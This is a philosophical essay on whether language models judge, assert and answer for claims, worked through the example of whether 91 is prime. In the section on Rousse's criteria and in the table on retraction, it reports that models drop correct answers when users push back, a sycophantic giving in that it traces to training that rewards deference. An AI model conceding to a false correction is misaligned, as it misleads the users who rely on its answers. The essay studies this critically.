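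Using the wanton to argue that machines cannot judge has a further problem. Frankfurt says that a wanton "may possess and employ rational faculties of a high order". The wanton addict can work out how to get the drug, so he presumably has views about who sells it and what it costs. Frankfurt denies that the addict is a person, but he does not deny that the addict judges. So a model could be a wanton and still judge that 91 is not prime.

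### The argument against machines

Without the analogy, the argument is:

1. To judge is to make up one's mind about something, and to know in doing so that one is judging.
2. Only a subject with a first-person standpoint can do this.
3. A language model is not such a subject.
4. So a language model doesn't judge.

The conclusion follows from the premises. The third premise needs separate support, because a model's use of the word "I" counts for very little either way. The text it learned from is full of people saying "I". (Experiments on whether models recognise their own output are better evidence, but recognising one's handwriting isn't the same as making up one's mind.)

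Reto Gubelmann (2024) supports something like the third premise by arguing that language models aren't agents. To speak is to act, he says, and acting requires intentions, which these models don't have. As a test, he imagines ChatGPT giving someone hopeless advice about hunting deer. If it were an agent, we could sensibly ask whether it had malfunctioned or had given bad advice on purpose to protect the deer. Gubelmann thinks this question makes no more sense for ChatGPT than for a watch that shows the wrong time. Even if its developers had added a rule to prevent harm, protecting the deer would be their goal, not the model's.

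Gubelmann thinks this is because only organisms have goals of their own. He takes this idea from Kant, who distinguished organisms from machines in the *Critique of the Power of Judgement* (1790). A watchmaker gives a watch its parts and purpose, whereas even a single cell organises its own matter, maintains its boundary with its surroundings, and dies when it stops doing so. Gubelmann calls this material autonomy. He distinguishes it from cognitive autonomy, finding one's own means to a goal, and moral autonomy, being able to reflect on whether the goal is a good one. In Kant's scheme, both of these require material autonomy.

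Gubelmann thinks language models have already upset this scheme. During training, a translation network developed a component that seems to work out what pronouns refer to, though no engineer had designed it to do so. He counts this as cognitive autonomy in something that isn't alive. So he doesn't rule out that machines might one day become agents, but he expects that by then they will be less artificial and more like non-biological organisms. A machine with moral autonomy but no material autonomy could move from one body to another, so Gubelmann thinks it would come close to proving that minds can exist independently of any particular body.

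His argument is directly about speech, but a pupil who works out the answer and keeps quiet has judged without speaking. To extend the argument to judgement, he would have to show that judging also depends on having goals of one's own, which isn't obvious. A man who no longer cares whether he lives can still work out that 7 divides 91. His cells go on repairing themselves meanwhile, but it is hard to see how this helps him reach the answer.

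Rousse doesn't begin with life. His criteria are agency, meaning the ability to make up and change one's mind; normativity, meaning that one's beliefs aim at truth and can fail; and unity, which is Kant's requirement. He then asks what a machine would need. Applied to 91, his four requirements are roughly these:

- The system stores "91 is not prime" as a position it has taken, and keeps it from one conversation to the next.
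- It detects conflicts between this position and its other positions or new evidence.
- It is motivated to resolve such conflicts by getting the answer right, and not by finding the most convenient reply.
- It changes its position when something shows that it was wrong, without waiting for developers to retrain it.

According to Rousse, some research programmes already aim at parts of this, including work on belief revision and on models that keep learning while in use, but none is sufficient. He thinks current language models clearly fail. In standard products, a correction that the model accepts in one conversation does not carry over to the next. Models also often abandon a correct answer when a user challenges it without good reason. If a user insists that 91 is prime and the model prints "You are right, I was mistaken", Rousse regards this as a reply that suits the conversation rather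 than the withdrawal of a belief.

Some of these failures seem easier to fix than others. The hosts in the Hangman experiment became far more consistent once they had a private note, so storing a position is fairly easy. Rousse blames the habit of giving in partly on training that rewards deference, and developers could presumably reward something else. His requirement of a motivation towards truth is harder to assess, because a system trained to defend correct answers might behave the same way with or without that motivation.

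### Animals and infants

If judging requires knowing that one judges, animals and very young children probably don't judge. Frankfurt counted all very young children and all non-human animals with desires as wantons. Rousse says a cat that comes running at the sound of a tin opener doesn't judge that someone is preparing food. It has learned to connect the sound with food, but it can't ask whether the sound is good evidence.

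That may be right about the cat, but it is less plausible about the toddler who hears the front door and says "Dada!", or the chimpanzee that sees one empty cup and reaches for the other. In Conant and Mulder's collection, Christopher Peacocke argues that a thinker can judge without having the concept of judgement. Such a thinker could judge that her father is home but not that she judges it, so judging something can't be the same as judging that one judges it. Peacocke suggests that she might still follow the norms of judgement through tacit knowledge, for example by relying on what she seems to see only when she really sees it.

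Defenders of the argument can reply that toddlers have a simpler state, and that the argument concerns the kind of judgement that self-conscious adults make. Stang reads Rödl's opening claim this way, as defining the topic. But then the argument shows only that models lack the adult kind of judgement. It leaves open whether a model that prints "No" is doing what the toddler does.

### A machine built to Kant's specification

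Another reply accepts that judgement requires unity but explains unity by how a system works. *Making sense of sensory input* (Evans, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues 2019) describes a program built on this idea, the Apperception Engine, named after Kant's term for self-consciousness. (This is Richard Evans, then at DeepMind and Imperial College London, not Gareth Evans.) The program makes sense of a sequence of sensor readings by constructing a symbolic theory of the objects and laws that could have caused them.

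The theory must explain the readings, but it must also meet a set of unity conditions, since a list of the readings would fit them too. These conditions require the theory's objects, properties and laws to form a coherent whole, and they exclude so many possible theories that the program can learn from very little data. Evans and colleagues tested whether it could predict later readings, work out earlier ones and fill in missing ones, and it did much better than the neural networks they compared it with. People can also read its theories. *Evaluating the Apperception Engine* (2020) says that large programs written by machines aren't always easy to understand but are certainly easier than a network's weights. The method had not yet been scaled up to much larger problems, though Evans and colleagues hoped it could be.

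The engine shows that engineers can turn at least part of Kant's idea into conditions that a program can satisfy. However, those conditions apply to the theory the engine builds, and a theory can be coherent without belonging to anyone. A physics textbook might meet the same conditions. The engine does more than a textbook, since it builds its theory and uses it to make predictions, and a functionalist might say that a unified subject is just a process that does this well enough. Kant's followers would answer that the engine still has no standpoint from which to ask whether its theory is true. The engine is also not a language model, so its success doesn't show that a language model has even the coherence these conditions require.

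### One subject or many?

A popular model may be running in thousands of conversations at once. If the subject is the model's weights, then at temperature 1 our imaginary model gives 73 users in every hundred the answer that 91 is not prime, and the other 27 the answer that it is. No shared consciousness brings these answers together, and the weights can't detect the conflict, so the self would be as divided as its answers.

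Rousse adds that developers can retrain a model or restore an earlier version, whereas people normally hold each other to account on the assumption that the same person persists. He suggests that some artificial systems might exist as many dispersed "flickers" rather than as one subject. O'Brien's argument about mistakes also involves time, because on her view a rational thinker has to keep track of her past judgements and compare them with the facts. A model that keeps nothing from yesterday's conversations can't do this for yesterday's answers.

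A single conversation is a better candidate. After a model writes "91 = 7 × 13", it computes every later word from text that includes the equation, so one process has access to both the premise and the question. That process can also correct something it wrote earlier. This doesn't show that it has a first-person standpoint, but being short-lived doesn't rule one out. A man whose brain injury prevents him from forming new memories can still divide 91 by 7 and make up his mind that it isn't prime, even though he may forget within minutes that anyone asked.

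## Endorsement as answering for a claim

In *Making It Explicit* (1994), the American philosopher Robert Brandom asks how a person who reports that something is red differs from a parrot trained to squawk "red" at red things. The parrot may be just as reliable, but it merely responds to red things, much as iron responds to damp by rusting.

Brandom's answer is that she knows what follows from the claim, what it rules out, and what would justify it. She knows that red things are coloured, that nothing is red and green all over, and that seeing something in daylight entitles her to call it red, but seeing it in a photographer's darkroom doesn't. Similarly, someone who understands "91 is not prime" knows that 91 must have a divisor other than 1 and itself, that a list of primes with 91 on it contains a mistake, and that the factorisation is a good reason for the claim but a hunch isn't.

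A language model does far better here than the parrot, since it can usually print what follows from "91 is not prime" and what would rule it out. But Brandom thinks that a person who makes a claim also enters a game of giving and asking for reasons, and has to answer for what she says. On this view, endorsing a claim means taking on a public status, like being married, that can't be found by examining her brain alone.

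### Commitment and entitlement

Someone who is committed to a claim is bound by whatever follows from it, and has to defend it or take it back if somebody gives a reason to doubt it. Someone who is entitled to a claim has the right to make it, for instance because she has a good argument for it or heard it from a person who was entitled to it. A pupil who says that 91 is not prime, but is only guessing, is committed to the claim without being entitled to it.

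Participants in a conversation keep score of one another's commitments and entitlements. Suppose that a chatbot can be a participant and that a user disagrees with it about 91.

| What happens | Commitments | Entitlements |
|---|---|---|
| The chatbot prints "91 is not prime" | The chatbot is committed to this, and so to 91 having a divisor other than 1 and itself | The user gives it the benefit of the doubt |
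| The user objects that 91 is prime because 2, 3 and 5 don't divide it | The user is committed to 91 being prime | The chatbot now needs a reason |
| The chatbot prints "91 = 7 × 13" | The chatbot is also committed to the equation | If the equation is right, the chatbot is entitled to its claim and the user isn't entitled to hers |
| The user multiplies 7 by 13 and gives in | The user drops her claim and accepts the chatbot's | The user now has her own reason for it |

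The user's objection was bad because she stopped too early. Showing in this way that 91 is prime requires trying every prime up to its square root, about 9.5, so she should have tried 7.

She could also have taken the chatbot's word for it. If a friend later asked her how she knew, she could refer him to the chatbot. Schlangen (2025), in *Meaningful Interaction with Unreal Speakers?*, a talk on conversations with chatbots, calls this "epistemic buck-passing", a term from the philosopher Sanford Goldberg. It works only if responsibility ends up with someone who has to answer for the claim. Schlangen argues that chatbots don't have to, so their users remain responsible, often without expecting it.

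The user in the table is certainly keeping score, but the chatbot may not be. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) argues that algorithms can set off scorekeeping in people without doing any themselves. Yet a chatbot can print a fair summary of who has claimed what, so it can keep score at least in the sense of keeping a record. Sambrotta (2026), in *Commentary on "LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons"*, thinks the chatbot falls short because it isn't bound by the score. He distinguishes following a rule from behaving in a way that happens to fit it, and says language models do only the latter because they learn which words tend to follow which. This looks like the redescription fallacy again. But Sambrotta is right that good behaviour alone doesn't show that a rule binds anybody, just as correct sums didn't show that Kripke's man meant "plus".

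In a passage that Schlangen quotes, Brandom describes commitment as a social status that the members of a community create by how they treat one another. If he is right, perhaps a chatbot is committed to what it says when enough people treat it as committed. Machines seem able to meet this condition easily, since, as *The Inconsistency Critique* (Petruzella 2026) points out, people already challenge what AI systems tell them and cite these systems as sources.

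People can give someone certain statuses by treating him as having them. A newborn baby can own a house, because the law says so and adults can look after the house for him. But treating the baby as if he had to defend a claim would accomplish nothing, because a commitment requires something of whoever has it. People can make a chatbot committed by treating it as committed only if the chatbot can meet that requirement or someone else meets it on the chatbot's behalf.

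### Silent judgement and insincere assertion

For Frege, an assertion makes a judgement known, so the judgement comes first. The British philosopher Michael Dummett reversed the order and proposed that judgement is assertion turned inwards. On his view, people learn to make claims aloud and then silently, much as children learn to read aloud before they read silently.

People often judge a claim true without asserting it, or assert one they don't believe. A pupil who works out that 91 is not prime and keeps quiet has judged without asserting. A swindler who insists that 91 is prime to win a bet asserts something he judges false. He is still committed to the claim, and if his victim demands a proof, he can't excuse himself by saying he never believed it. So if endorsing a claim means accepting it as one's own view, a public commitment isn't enough for endorsement.

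Brandom's followers could say that the pupil can endorse a claim privately only because she has learned to make public commitments. People may learn to judge claims like "91 is not prime" this way. The account is less plausible for a toddler who hears the door and knows that her father is home, because she seems to know this before she can defend a claim to anyone.

The debate about whether chatbots assert therefore doesn't settle whether they judge. A chatbot that couldn't assert anything might still judge, as the silent pupil does, unless Dummett is right. An assertion by a chatbot wouldn't prove that it had judged what it asserted, though it might show that the chatbot can have beliefs. *Fictionalism about Chatbots* (Mallory 2023) cites Bernard Williams's argument that asserting involves deciding whether to say what one believes. On this view, only something that could be insincere can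 make assertions.

Models seem to have learned to connect assertion with belief. *Assertion and Belief* (2026) tested models on Moore's sentence about rain, now known as Moore's paradox. It had them indicate what an imaginary speaker, Robin, might say in 12 situations, and compared the results with four possible rules. Under the loosest rule, Robin could say anything true. The rule that seemed to fit best allowed her to say only what she believes, except when she isn't asserting anything, such as when she reads aloud or teases someone. But a model can learn this rule without being subject to it, just as a commentator can know the rules of football without playing.

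### Do chatbots assert?

*Chatting with Bots* (Williams and Bayne 2024) gives three reasons to think that chatbots might make assertions. First, chatbots are partly meant to give people information. Second, they seem to switch between stating facts and doing other things, and people who complain when a chatbot invents a fact don't complain when it invents a story they asked for. Third, unlike clocks and recorded announcements, chatbots can explain their claims, defend them and take them back.

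Butlin and Viebahn (2025), in *AI assertion*, argue that present language models can't assert. On their view, an asserter's outputs must have a descriptive function, which means roughly that they are there to say how things are, and the people it deals with must be able to sanction it. Models that have only been pretrained don't meet the first requirement, because their outputs merely have the function of being likely continuations. If such a model continues a careless pupil's homework with "91 is prime", the output fulfils that function even though 91 isn't prime. Further training for correctness may give a model's outputs a descriptive function, but Butlin and Viebahn think that nobody can sanction even such a model.

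As Williams and Bayne explain their argument, people can sanction a speaker only if:

1. they keep track of how credible the speaker is;
2. the speaker is sensitive to this; and
3. losing credibility is bad for the speaker.

People notice which chatbots are reliable, and some models may be sensitive to this, since people's ratings shape them during posttraining. But Butlin and Viebahn argue that losing credibility isn't bad for a model, because it has no interests. To have interests, it would probably have to be conscious or care about something. To explain why they require interests, they imagine a thermometer with a button for reporting wrong readings. After enough people have pressed the button, the thermometer cleans and recalibrates itself. It meets the other two conditions, but it is hard to believe that it makes assertions about the temperature.

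Williams and Bayne describe a dilemma. Denying that chatbots can make assertions leaves unexplained why they seem to, while accepting it means answering several serious objections: that chatbots don't understand their words, have no beliefs or intentions, can't think about their listeners' minds, and aren't subject to the norms of assertion. Gubelmann's argument that chatbots aren't agents belongs with the objection about beliefs and intentions.

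Williams and Bayne's solution is a middle category, proto-assertion. Just as a child can take a few hesitant steps before she can walk, a toddler who answers "zoo!" when someone asks what she did today is on the way to asserting that she went to the zoo. She partly understands the word and can learn from correction, but she doesn't worry about her reputation for honesty. Williams and Bayne think that chatbots also have some of the abilities that assertion requires, to some degree, but in a different mixture. For example, a chatbot can defend "91 is not prime" much better than a toddler can defend "zoo!", but the toddler is reporting something she experienced.

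They say the thermometer isn't even a proto-asserter, because it can't explain its readings, understands nothing and has no states resembling beliefs. If someone added these features one by one, it would become less obvious that the thermometer was asserting nothing.

The philosophers Mitchell Green and Jan Michel object that speech acts don't come in degrees. Someone has either made a bet or they haven't. But responsibility for an act can come in degrees even if the act doesn't. People expect a six-year-old to own up to breaking a window but not to pay for it. Sambrotta objects instead that chatbots respond to statistical norms and don't even partly grasp the norms of reasoning. This is harder to assess, because a partial grasp and a good imitation can look the same from outside. Williams and Bayne also leave open what a listener may do with a proto-assertion, including whether she may pass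 responsibility for the claim to whatever produced it.

Mallory avoids the dilemma by treating conversation with a chatbot as make-believe. He says the outputs literally mean nothing, but users pretend that a speaker produced them. Similarly, an actor can use a banana as a dagger, whatever the farmer who grew it intended. People can also learn facts from a pretence, as when someone explains that the town of Crotone is on the arch of the Italian boot. A user could learn that 91 is not prime in the same way. If the chatbot then takes its answer back, it does so only within the pretence. But a user who has lost money by relying on "91 is prime" isn't pretending when they complain. People also get annoyed with misleading maps, but they complain to the publisher, not to the map.

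### Thinking of the listener

The British philosopher Paul Grice thought that a speaker must have quite complicated intentions towards the listener. To assert that 91 is not prime, he must intend her to believe it, intend her to recognise that he intends this, and intend her to believe it partly because she recognises it. These intentions seem to require a theory of mind, which is an understanding of what other people think and want and how this makes them behave. Tiehen (2026), in *LLMs Lack a Theory of Mind and So Can't Perform Speech Acts*, argues as follows:

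1. Language models can't learn or understand causal relations.
2. A theory of mind is a causal theory.
3. So language models have no theory of mind.
4. Performing a speech act requires communicative intentions of Grice's sort, which require a theory of mind.
5. So language models can't perform speech acts.

Tiehen bases the opening premise on the computer scientist Judea Pearl's argument that knowing which things occur together isn't enough to know what causes what. A falling barometer predicts a storm, but nobody can start a storm by pushing the needle down. It isn't clear that this limits language models, because the text they learn from describes many occasions when people changed something and what happened as a result. Many systems can also run a program, change it and run it again.

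Language models do fairly well on tests of theory of mind, which Tiehen attributes to a different mechanism from the one people use. Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2026) support him to some extent in *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*. They looked for a causal model of mental states behind GPT-4o's correct answers and did not find one. But GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models may differ. *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (2025) argues that much of the disagreement arises because it is unclear what "having" a theory of mind means. If matching people's answers were enough, a model could have a theory of mind whatever its mechanism, so Tiehen needs a stricter definition.

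His claim about intentions is more doubtful. A pupil who writes "91 is not prime" in an exam doesn't intend to make the examiner believe it, because he already does. She still asserts it, and would lose marks if it were wrong. Williams and Bayne add that ordinary adult conversation may often not involve such elaborate thoughts about other minds.

In *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, Almotahari (2025) gives another reason why the listener matters. A cooperative speaker has what Almotahari calls discursive respect, a disposition to give proper weight to what the listener wants from the conversation and to act accordingly. If the listener wants to know whether 91 is prime, the speaker tries to get the answer right for her. Almotahari argues that nobody can assert anything without being able to speak cooperatively, and that language models can't speak cooperatively because they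 have no discursive respect.

To show that chatbots have no respect for their users, Almotahari looks at what users owe them. When two people cooperate and one treats the other with respect, the other ought to return it, or she is taking advantage of him. Someone who walks off while a friend is in mid-sentence therefore owes the friend an explanation or an apology, but a user who closes the tab while a chatbot is still printing owes it nothing. Almotahari concludes that the chatbot had no respect for her. He suggests that this is because a model can't suffer the relevant kind of harm. Being ignored can make a person feel small, but nothing like that can happen to present-day models.

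The step from "she owes it nothing" to "it has no respect for her" is weak. If the chatbot aims to help her, and she leaves because she has already read "No, 91 = 7 × 13", she hasn't neglected its aim. She may also owe it nothing simply because nothing can hurt it, which concerns its welfare rather than how it deals with her question. Almotahari himself says that taking advantage of a partner can be unfair even if it doesn't interfere with anyone's goals, so it isn't clear why taking advantage would have to be able to hurt anyone's feelings to be unfair.

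He also discusses Ori Freiman and Boaz Miller's question of why an airport announcement is an assertion when an employee makes it but not when a computer does. Almotahari answers that listeners gain knowledge from the two in different ways. If they learned that the employee didn't care whether they caught their flights, they would have less reason to take her word. That is true of people because indifference tends to make them careless, but a computer that cares about nobody may be very accurate.

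(Almotahari uses "assertion" in a technical sense, for a particular way of passing on knowledge, and accepts that very young children don't assert in this sense either.)

### Who pays and who explains

Imagine two chatbots that tell a user that 91 is prime. When she points out that 7 × 13 = 91, both print an apology and the correct answer. The only difference is that one chatbot's operator compensates users for its errors, so if she lost a £50 bet by relying on that chatbot's answer, the operator pays her £50.

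Löhr (2025), in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, thinks that false statements raise a special problem about responsibility. When a self-driving car kills someone, people look for somebody to hold responsible. But a person who tells a friend that the bank is open on Sundays is responsible to that friend in particular for the claim being true, and the friend can complain to him if it isn't. In Löhr's example, a digital assistant gives its user the wrong time for a film, apologises, and later promises to be more careful. The user's complaint is against the assistant, which doesn't seem capable of being responsible, and nobody else seems to be responsible either. Löhr concludes that either chatbots don't really speak or we should broaden our concept of responsibility, and he prefers the second option.

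A common answer to this problem is that chatbots speak on behalf of someone else. Philip Nickel compares them to an eight-year-old whose father sends her to buy flour and is responsible for the request she makes. As Williams and Bayne point out, no one has the father's role for an ordinary chatbot, because nobody decided what it would print about 91. The answer works better for Green and Michel's example of a police department that uses an AI system to issue traffic fines and endorses them in advance, but then the department makes the claim, not the system. Butlin and Viebahn add that a spokesman with some freedom in what he says makes his own assertions about what his employer thinks, but he then needs all the abilities that other asserters need.

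| | It retracts when corrected | Its operator also pays |
|---|---|---|
| Butlin and Viebahn | No assertion, because losing credibility isn't bad for it | Still none by the chatbot, though the operator might assert things through it |
| Williams and Bayne | Proto-assertion, and the retraction is part of the evidence | The same, since the payment doesn't change its abilities |
| Almotahari | No assertion, because the user still owes it no respect | The same, whatever she owes the operator |
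| Tiehen | No speech act, and so no real retraction | The same |
| Löhr | It apologises but can't be responsible in the usual sense | The user gets her money, but her complaint was against the chatbot |

The verdicts in the middle column depend on the chatbot retracting for a good reason. If it retracts just as readily when the user is wrong, as chatbots sometimes do, it is only responding to disagreement, much as the parrot responds to red.

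Payment doesn't show that the operator endorsed the answer. An operator can refund the £50 without ever having held that 91 is prime, just as an insurance company pays for a crash without having driven the car. But if the chatbot shows the user why the answer was wrong and the operator covers her loss, together they may give her everything she could demand from a responsible person. Similarly, in a shop, an assistant may explain a mistake and the owner pay for it.

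So several parties can share in answering for a claim, but they don't seem able to share in accepting it as their own view. If neither the operator nor the chatbot has an opinion about 91, dealing with the complaint together, however well, doesn't give them one.

### Must a sanction matter to the speaker?

Schlangen, who also denies that chatbots assert, argues that commitments require sanctions: "If it cannot have consequences when broken, it's not a commitment." People who break commitments face consequences ranging from mild annoyance to prison. Chatbots face consequences too, since users can abandon a bad one and developers can retrain it. Schlangen accepts that this gives some semblance of accountability, but only in aggregate. Retraining does nothing for the user who has already been misled and lost her bet.

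He considers making chatbots legal persons as well, but the responsibility of a legal person, such as a company, eventually falls on human beings.

None of this shows that the consequences have to be bad for the speaker. Suppose a dying man who no longer cares what anyone thinks of him tells his nurse that 91 is prime, and she shows him the factorisation. Losing credibility is no longer bad for him, but he has still made a claim and ought to take it back. Butlin and Viebahn could reply that he learned to make claims among people whose opinion of him did matter. That would explain how he became answerable, but what makes him answerable now is more likely that he understands the nurse's objection and can see that it proves him wrong.

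If so, the self-calibrating thermometer was a misleading example. It has no interests, but it also cannot understand what a complaint is about. Pressing its button provides no reason to think the temperature was 18 degrees rather than 20, and the thermometer would recalibrate the same way if a child pressed the button for fun.

Sanctions that matter to a speaker give her a reason to check before she speaks, so a stranger can often rely on her without knowing her record. The user of a chatbot that has nothing to lose has to rely on its record, or on what the user knows of how its developers trained and tested it. That is a good reason to be more careful about taking a chatbot's word, but a careless speaker with nothing to lose can still make a claim and be wrong.

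## Judgement as caring about the truth

A woman doing sums in her head on a bus gets 91 for 7 × 13, then 81 when she tries again. Nobody will ever ask her about it, but she works it out a third time because she wants to get it right. Some philosophers think that computers lack this concern, and that nothing can judge without it. Their question is whether being wrong matters to a speaker, apart from what happens when others catch her mistake.

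### Computers that don't give a damn

The American philosopher John Haugeland complained that computers "don't give a damn". He supported this in a 1979 essay, "Understanding Natural Language", with an anecdote reproduced in *The Prospects for AI*, a set of Lancaster University course notes. A friend of his kept a white rat that followed her around the campus. One day a dog frightened it, and it ran so far up the leg of her jeans that moving might have crushed it. She "very sheepishly" let down her jeans and pulled it out, and passers-by applauded.

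German has several words for "sheepish", which suggest that someone is simple, stupid or bashful. To choose the right one, a translator has to appreciate that the incident described was embarrassing. Haugeland thought that to understand embarrassment, someone must have a sense of self that matters to her and that an awkward moment can compromise. He called this existential holism. According to other kinds of holism, readers need common sense or a grasp of the whole situation to understand a sentence. For example, they need common sense to know that "it" refers to the raincoat in "I left my raincoat in the bathtub, because it was still wet". According to existential holism, they must also be beings to whom things matter.

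This has probably turned out to be wrong as a prediction about translation. A current language model can usually pick a suitable German word, because people have written a great deal about embarrassing incidents. Haugeland's defenders can reply that translating the story correctly isn't the same as understanding it. *Haugeland's understanding* (Lemelin 2025) argues that caring and taking responsibility make understanding possible, and criticises "additive" theories, which treat understanding as a set of abilities to which something else could be added. But if a machine can pass Haugeland's test without caring, the test no longer supports his claim. It is also hard to see how embarrassment is relevant to a judgement about 91.

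### Claims that can fail

Haugeland later gave an account that fits arithmetic better. In an interview with Pagondiotis, *Intelligence and the ability to take responsibility* (2006), he asks how anything can be about anything. The numeral on a page is about 91 because people use it that way, so its meaning comes from them. He wanted to know where meaning comes from when nothing else has supplied it. He thought this ultimately came down to how it is possible to be right or wrong about things, where the things themselves determine which.

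Haugeland's main example is science. Scientists have skilled ways of getting results, and their laws rule out many of the results they might get, so their observations can conflict with their theories. Someone who didn't care about such conflicts couldn't be a scientist, because trying to resolve them drives research. Haugeland thought that astrology lacks credibility because astrologers don't risk such conflicts.

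Chess also has standards of this kind, and *Conventionalism, Objectivity and Constitution* treats it as perhaps the best example of what Haugeland had in mind. If a rook seems to have moved diagonally, a player who cares about the game will check whether she misremembered its position or her opponent cheated. If the pieces kept moving in any direction, she would have to conclude that the game wasn't chess. The essay objects that Haugeland's account makes our relation to the world too much like a convention. People invented the rules of chess, but nobody decided that 7 should divide 91.

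The woman on the bus cares in the way Haugeland means. She knows that 7 × 13 can't be both 91 and 81, so she looks for her mistake. Haugeland called this ordinary responsibility and distinguished it from a deeper kind, the willingness to give up a whole way of thinking if the conflicts won't go away. Frege had to do this after Bertrand Russell wrote to him in 1902 about a contradiction in the system from which Frege had hoped to derive arithmetic. He tried to repair the system and eventually abandoned the project.

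Haugeland was "quite confident" that computational machines can't take responsibility. He said that people can refuse to follow a rule, but a computer can't refuse to run whatever program has the highest priority. This argument doesn't show much about judgement. Nerve cells can't refuse to fire either, yet the person they belong to can change her mind. And when the woman sees that 7 × 13 is 91, she isn't free to decide that 91 is prime after all. Haugeland called the suggestion that a person who refuses a rule is only following a higher-priority one "absurd, and even vile", but he didn't say in the interview what was wrong with it.

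### Smith's reckoning and judgement

Brian Cantwell Smith, a philosopher and computer scientist at the University of Toronto, developed Haugeland's idea in *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019). Smith, in *Reckoning and Judgment*, the abstract of a talk, distinguishes two kinds of intelligence. Reckoning is the calculating kind that computers excel at. Judgement is dispassionate, deliberative thought, "grounded in ethical commitment and responsible action", that suits the situation. In *What’s Still Lacking in Artificial Intelligence*, an article for Scientific American, he explains what a system would need in order to have judgement. It must:

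- be oriented towards the world itself, and not only towards the representations it receives;
- distinguish appearance from reality, and defer to reality when they conflict;
- recognise when something that seems to have happened is impossible;
- have something at stake, so that the world can harm it;
- care about what it is thinking about, and stand up for the truth;
- treat everything it thinks about as part of a single world, and be ready to replace its concepts if they don't do that world justice.

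Smith says that if the coffee cup in front of him seemed to jump two inches into the air, he wouldn't believe it. He would suspect that he had blinked, somebody had jostled his desk, or there was an earthquake. Similarly, if a calculator shows 13.2 when the woman divides 91 by 7, she will assume that she pressed a wrong key.

drossbucket's *Let's try and understand Brian Cantwell Smith again* quotes another of his examples, in which a computer is about to copy a file to a USB stick. Just before it starts, a trickster swaps the stick for his own, and the computer copies the file to that one. A person might not notice the swap either, but Smith says the computer couldn't even make sense of the difference, because it can't distinguish that particular stick from whatever is in the slot. A chatbot that can run commands is better placed, since it can at least describe such a swap and might check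 the stick's serial number before copying.

Smith denies that faster processors, more data and better algorithms will produce judgement. Early AI programs reasoned in many steps from a small number of facts, and their designers assumed that the world comes already divided into objects and properties, when in fact how people divide it up depends partly on their interests, culture and projects. Neural networks do better because they combine a vast number of weak clues and keep much more of the detail. But Smith says that both kinds of system only manipulate representations they receive as input. More computing power would improve the representations without making the system care whether they fit the world. He also thinks that no finite model of the world can contain everything relevant, which is why parents leave their children with adults. Another child might follow every instruction and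 still let a disaster happen.

This shows that computing power and caring differ, but not that a system could never come to care through training. A brain also works only on the signals it receives, yet Smith is oriented towards his coffee. Smith would have to say what else the brain does and why no computer could do it. drossbucket, who is sympathetic to him, found it hard to tell when he was sketching a specific mechanism and when he was leaving room for a future theory.

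### How many people would pass?

Smith uses "judgement" to mean what people are missing when we say they "lack judgement", and he compares it to practical wisdom. But people who lack judgement in this sense still judge things all the time. A gambler who is certain his number is due has foolishly taken something to be true, but he has still taken it to be true. So a machine could fall far short of Smith's ideal and still judge that 91 is not prime.

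If a judgement had to meet the whole list at the moment someone made it, few human judgements would qualify. A man who sniffs the milk and decides it has gone off isn't questioning his concepts or committing himself to the world as a whole. Smith knows this, and describes judgement as something people have at their best and ought to aspire to.

Perhaps the list describes abilities that a person has but isn't always using. The man would be surprised if the milk floated out of the carton, and he would look for an explanation. On that reading most adult judgements pass, but the toddler who says "Dada!" when she hears the door passes only in part. She cares very much whether it is her father, and the world can certainly harm her, but she can't yet criticise her own concepts. It is therefore possible to meet some of Smith's requirements without meeting others. Many animals care about things and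 are vulnerable, but even among adults, few often question the concepts they think with. A chatbot may be closer to questioning its concepts than to caring about things and being vulnerable.

We also have reason to be suspicious of definitions that emphasise whatever machines still can't do. In the eighteenth century, people took great skill at mental arithmetic as a sign of genius, but calculation came to seem mindless after machines took it over. Haugeland can't have raised his standard in response to machines' success with language, though, because he was already demanding that they care in 1979, when they could do very little with it.

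The ideal is even less helpful for deciding when to use machines. Smith fears that people will give machines tasks that require judgement, but he provides no clear way to identify those tasks. People can exercise judgement, but that doesn't show that they usually do. A hospital choosing between a doctor and a program to read its scans needs to know how often each is wrong and how much harm their mistakes do. The program might be the better choice even if it cares about nothing. A utilitarian might say the same of some moral decisions, since she thinks the right action is the one with the best consequences, and working these out takes a lot of data and calculation.

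### The charge of bullshit

Harry Frankfurt, who invented the wanton addict, also wrote the essay "On Bullshit". A liar has to pay attention to the truth because he misrepresents the facts or his beliefs about them, but a bullshitter doesn't have to. In the passage quoted in Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit*, Frankfurt says that the bullshitter need not deceive anyone about the facts, but does try to deceive people about "his enterprise". He seems to be telling them how things are, but he doesn't care whether what he says is true.

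Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater argued in 2024 that "bullshit" describes ChatGPT's output better than "hallucinations". Wyatt explains in *Output first* that they distinguish soft bullshit, which requires only indifference to the truth, from hard bullshit, which also requires an intention to mislead people about what one is doing. They are sure that language models produce at least the soft kind, because a model is indifferent to the truth whether or not it has intentions. If it has none, it doesn't intend to say anything true. If it has some, they are intentions to produce convincing text, because its designers built it to do that.

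The first half of this argument also applies to a rock. Hicks, Humphries and Slater reply that rocks, unlike ChatGPT, don't produce text that looks as if it states facts. This difference is real, but it doesn't make ChatGPT indifferent in the way a careless politician is. The philosophers David Gunkel and Simon Coghlan, whose objections Wyatt summarises, point out that a human bullshitter can care about the truth, but it is very controversial whether a model can. The second half assumes that designers build models only to be convincing, which is doubtful when they also train them to be correct.

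The argument also implies that everything a model prints is bullshit, including "No, because 91 = 7 × 13". Wyatt finds this implausible. He compares a chatbot that invents five philosophy articles with one that finds real flaws in a draft paper, and proposes looking only at the output. On his account, an assertion offered as a contribution to an inquiry is bullshit if it furthers none of the inquiry's aims. The answer about 91 isn't bullshit by this standard, but neither is a lucky guess, so we can't use it to tell whether the model judged anything.

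Even a complete bullshitter can judge. He may know that what he says is false, just as a swindler who bets that 91 is prime may know that it isn't. His indifference to the truth shows only that he isn't endorsing what he says.

### Evidence and preference

Giannakidou and Mari (2024), in *The Human and the Mechanical*, reach a similar conclusion from linguistics. They say that an honest speaker can say "It is raining" only if she is committed to its truth. If she is less sure, she can say that it *must* be raining, and if she is less sure still, that it *might* be. "It must be raining" sounds odd from someone watching the rain, because she has better evidence than "must" implies. Speakers evidently keep track of how good their evidence is.

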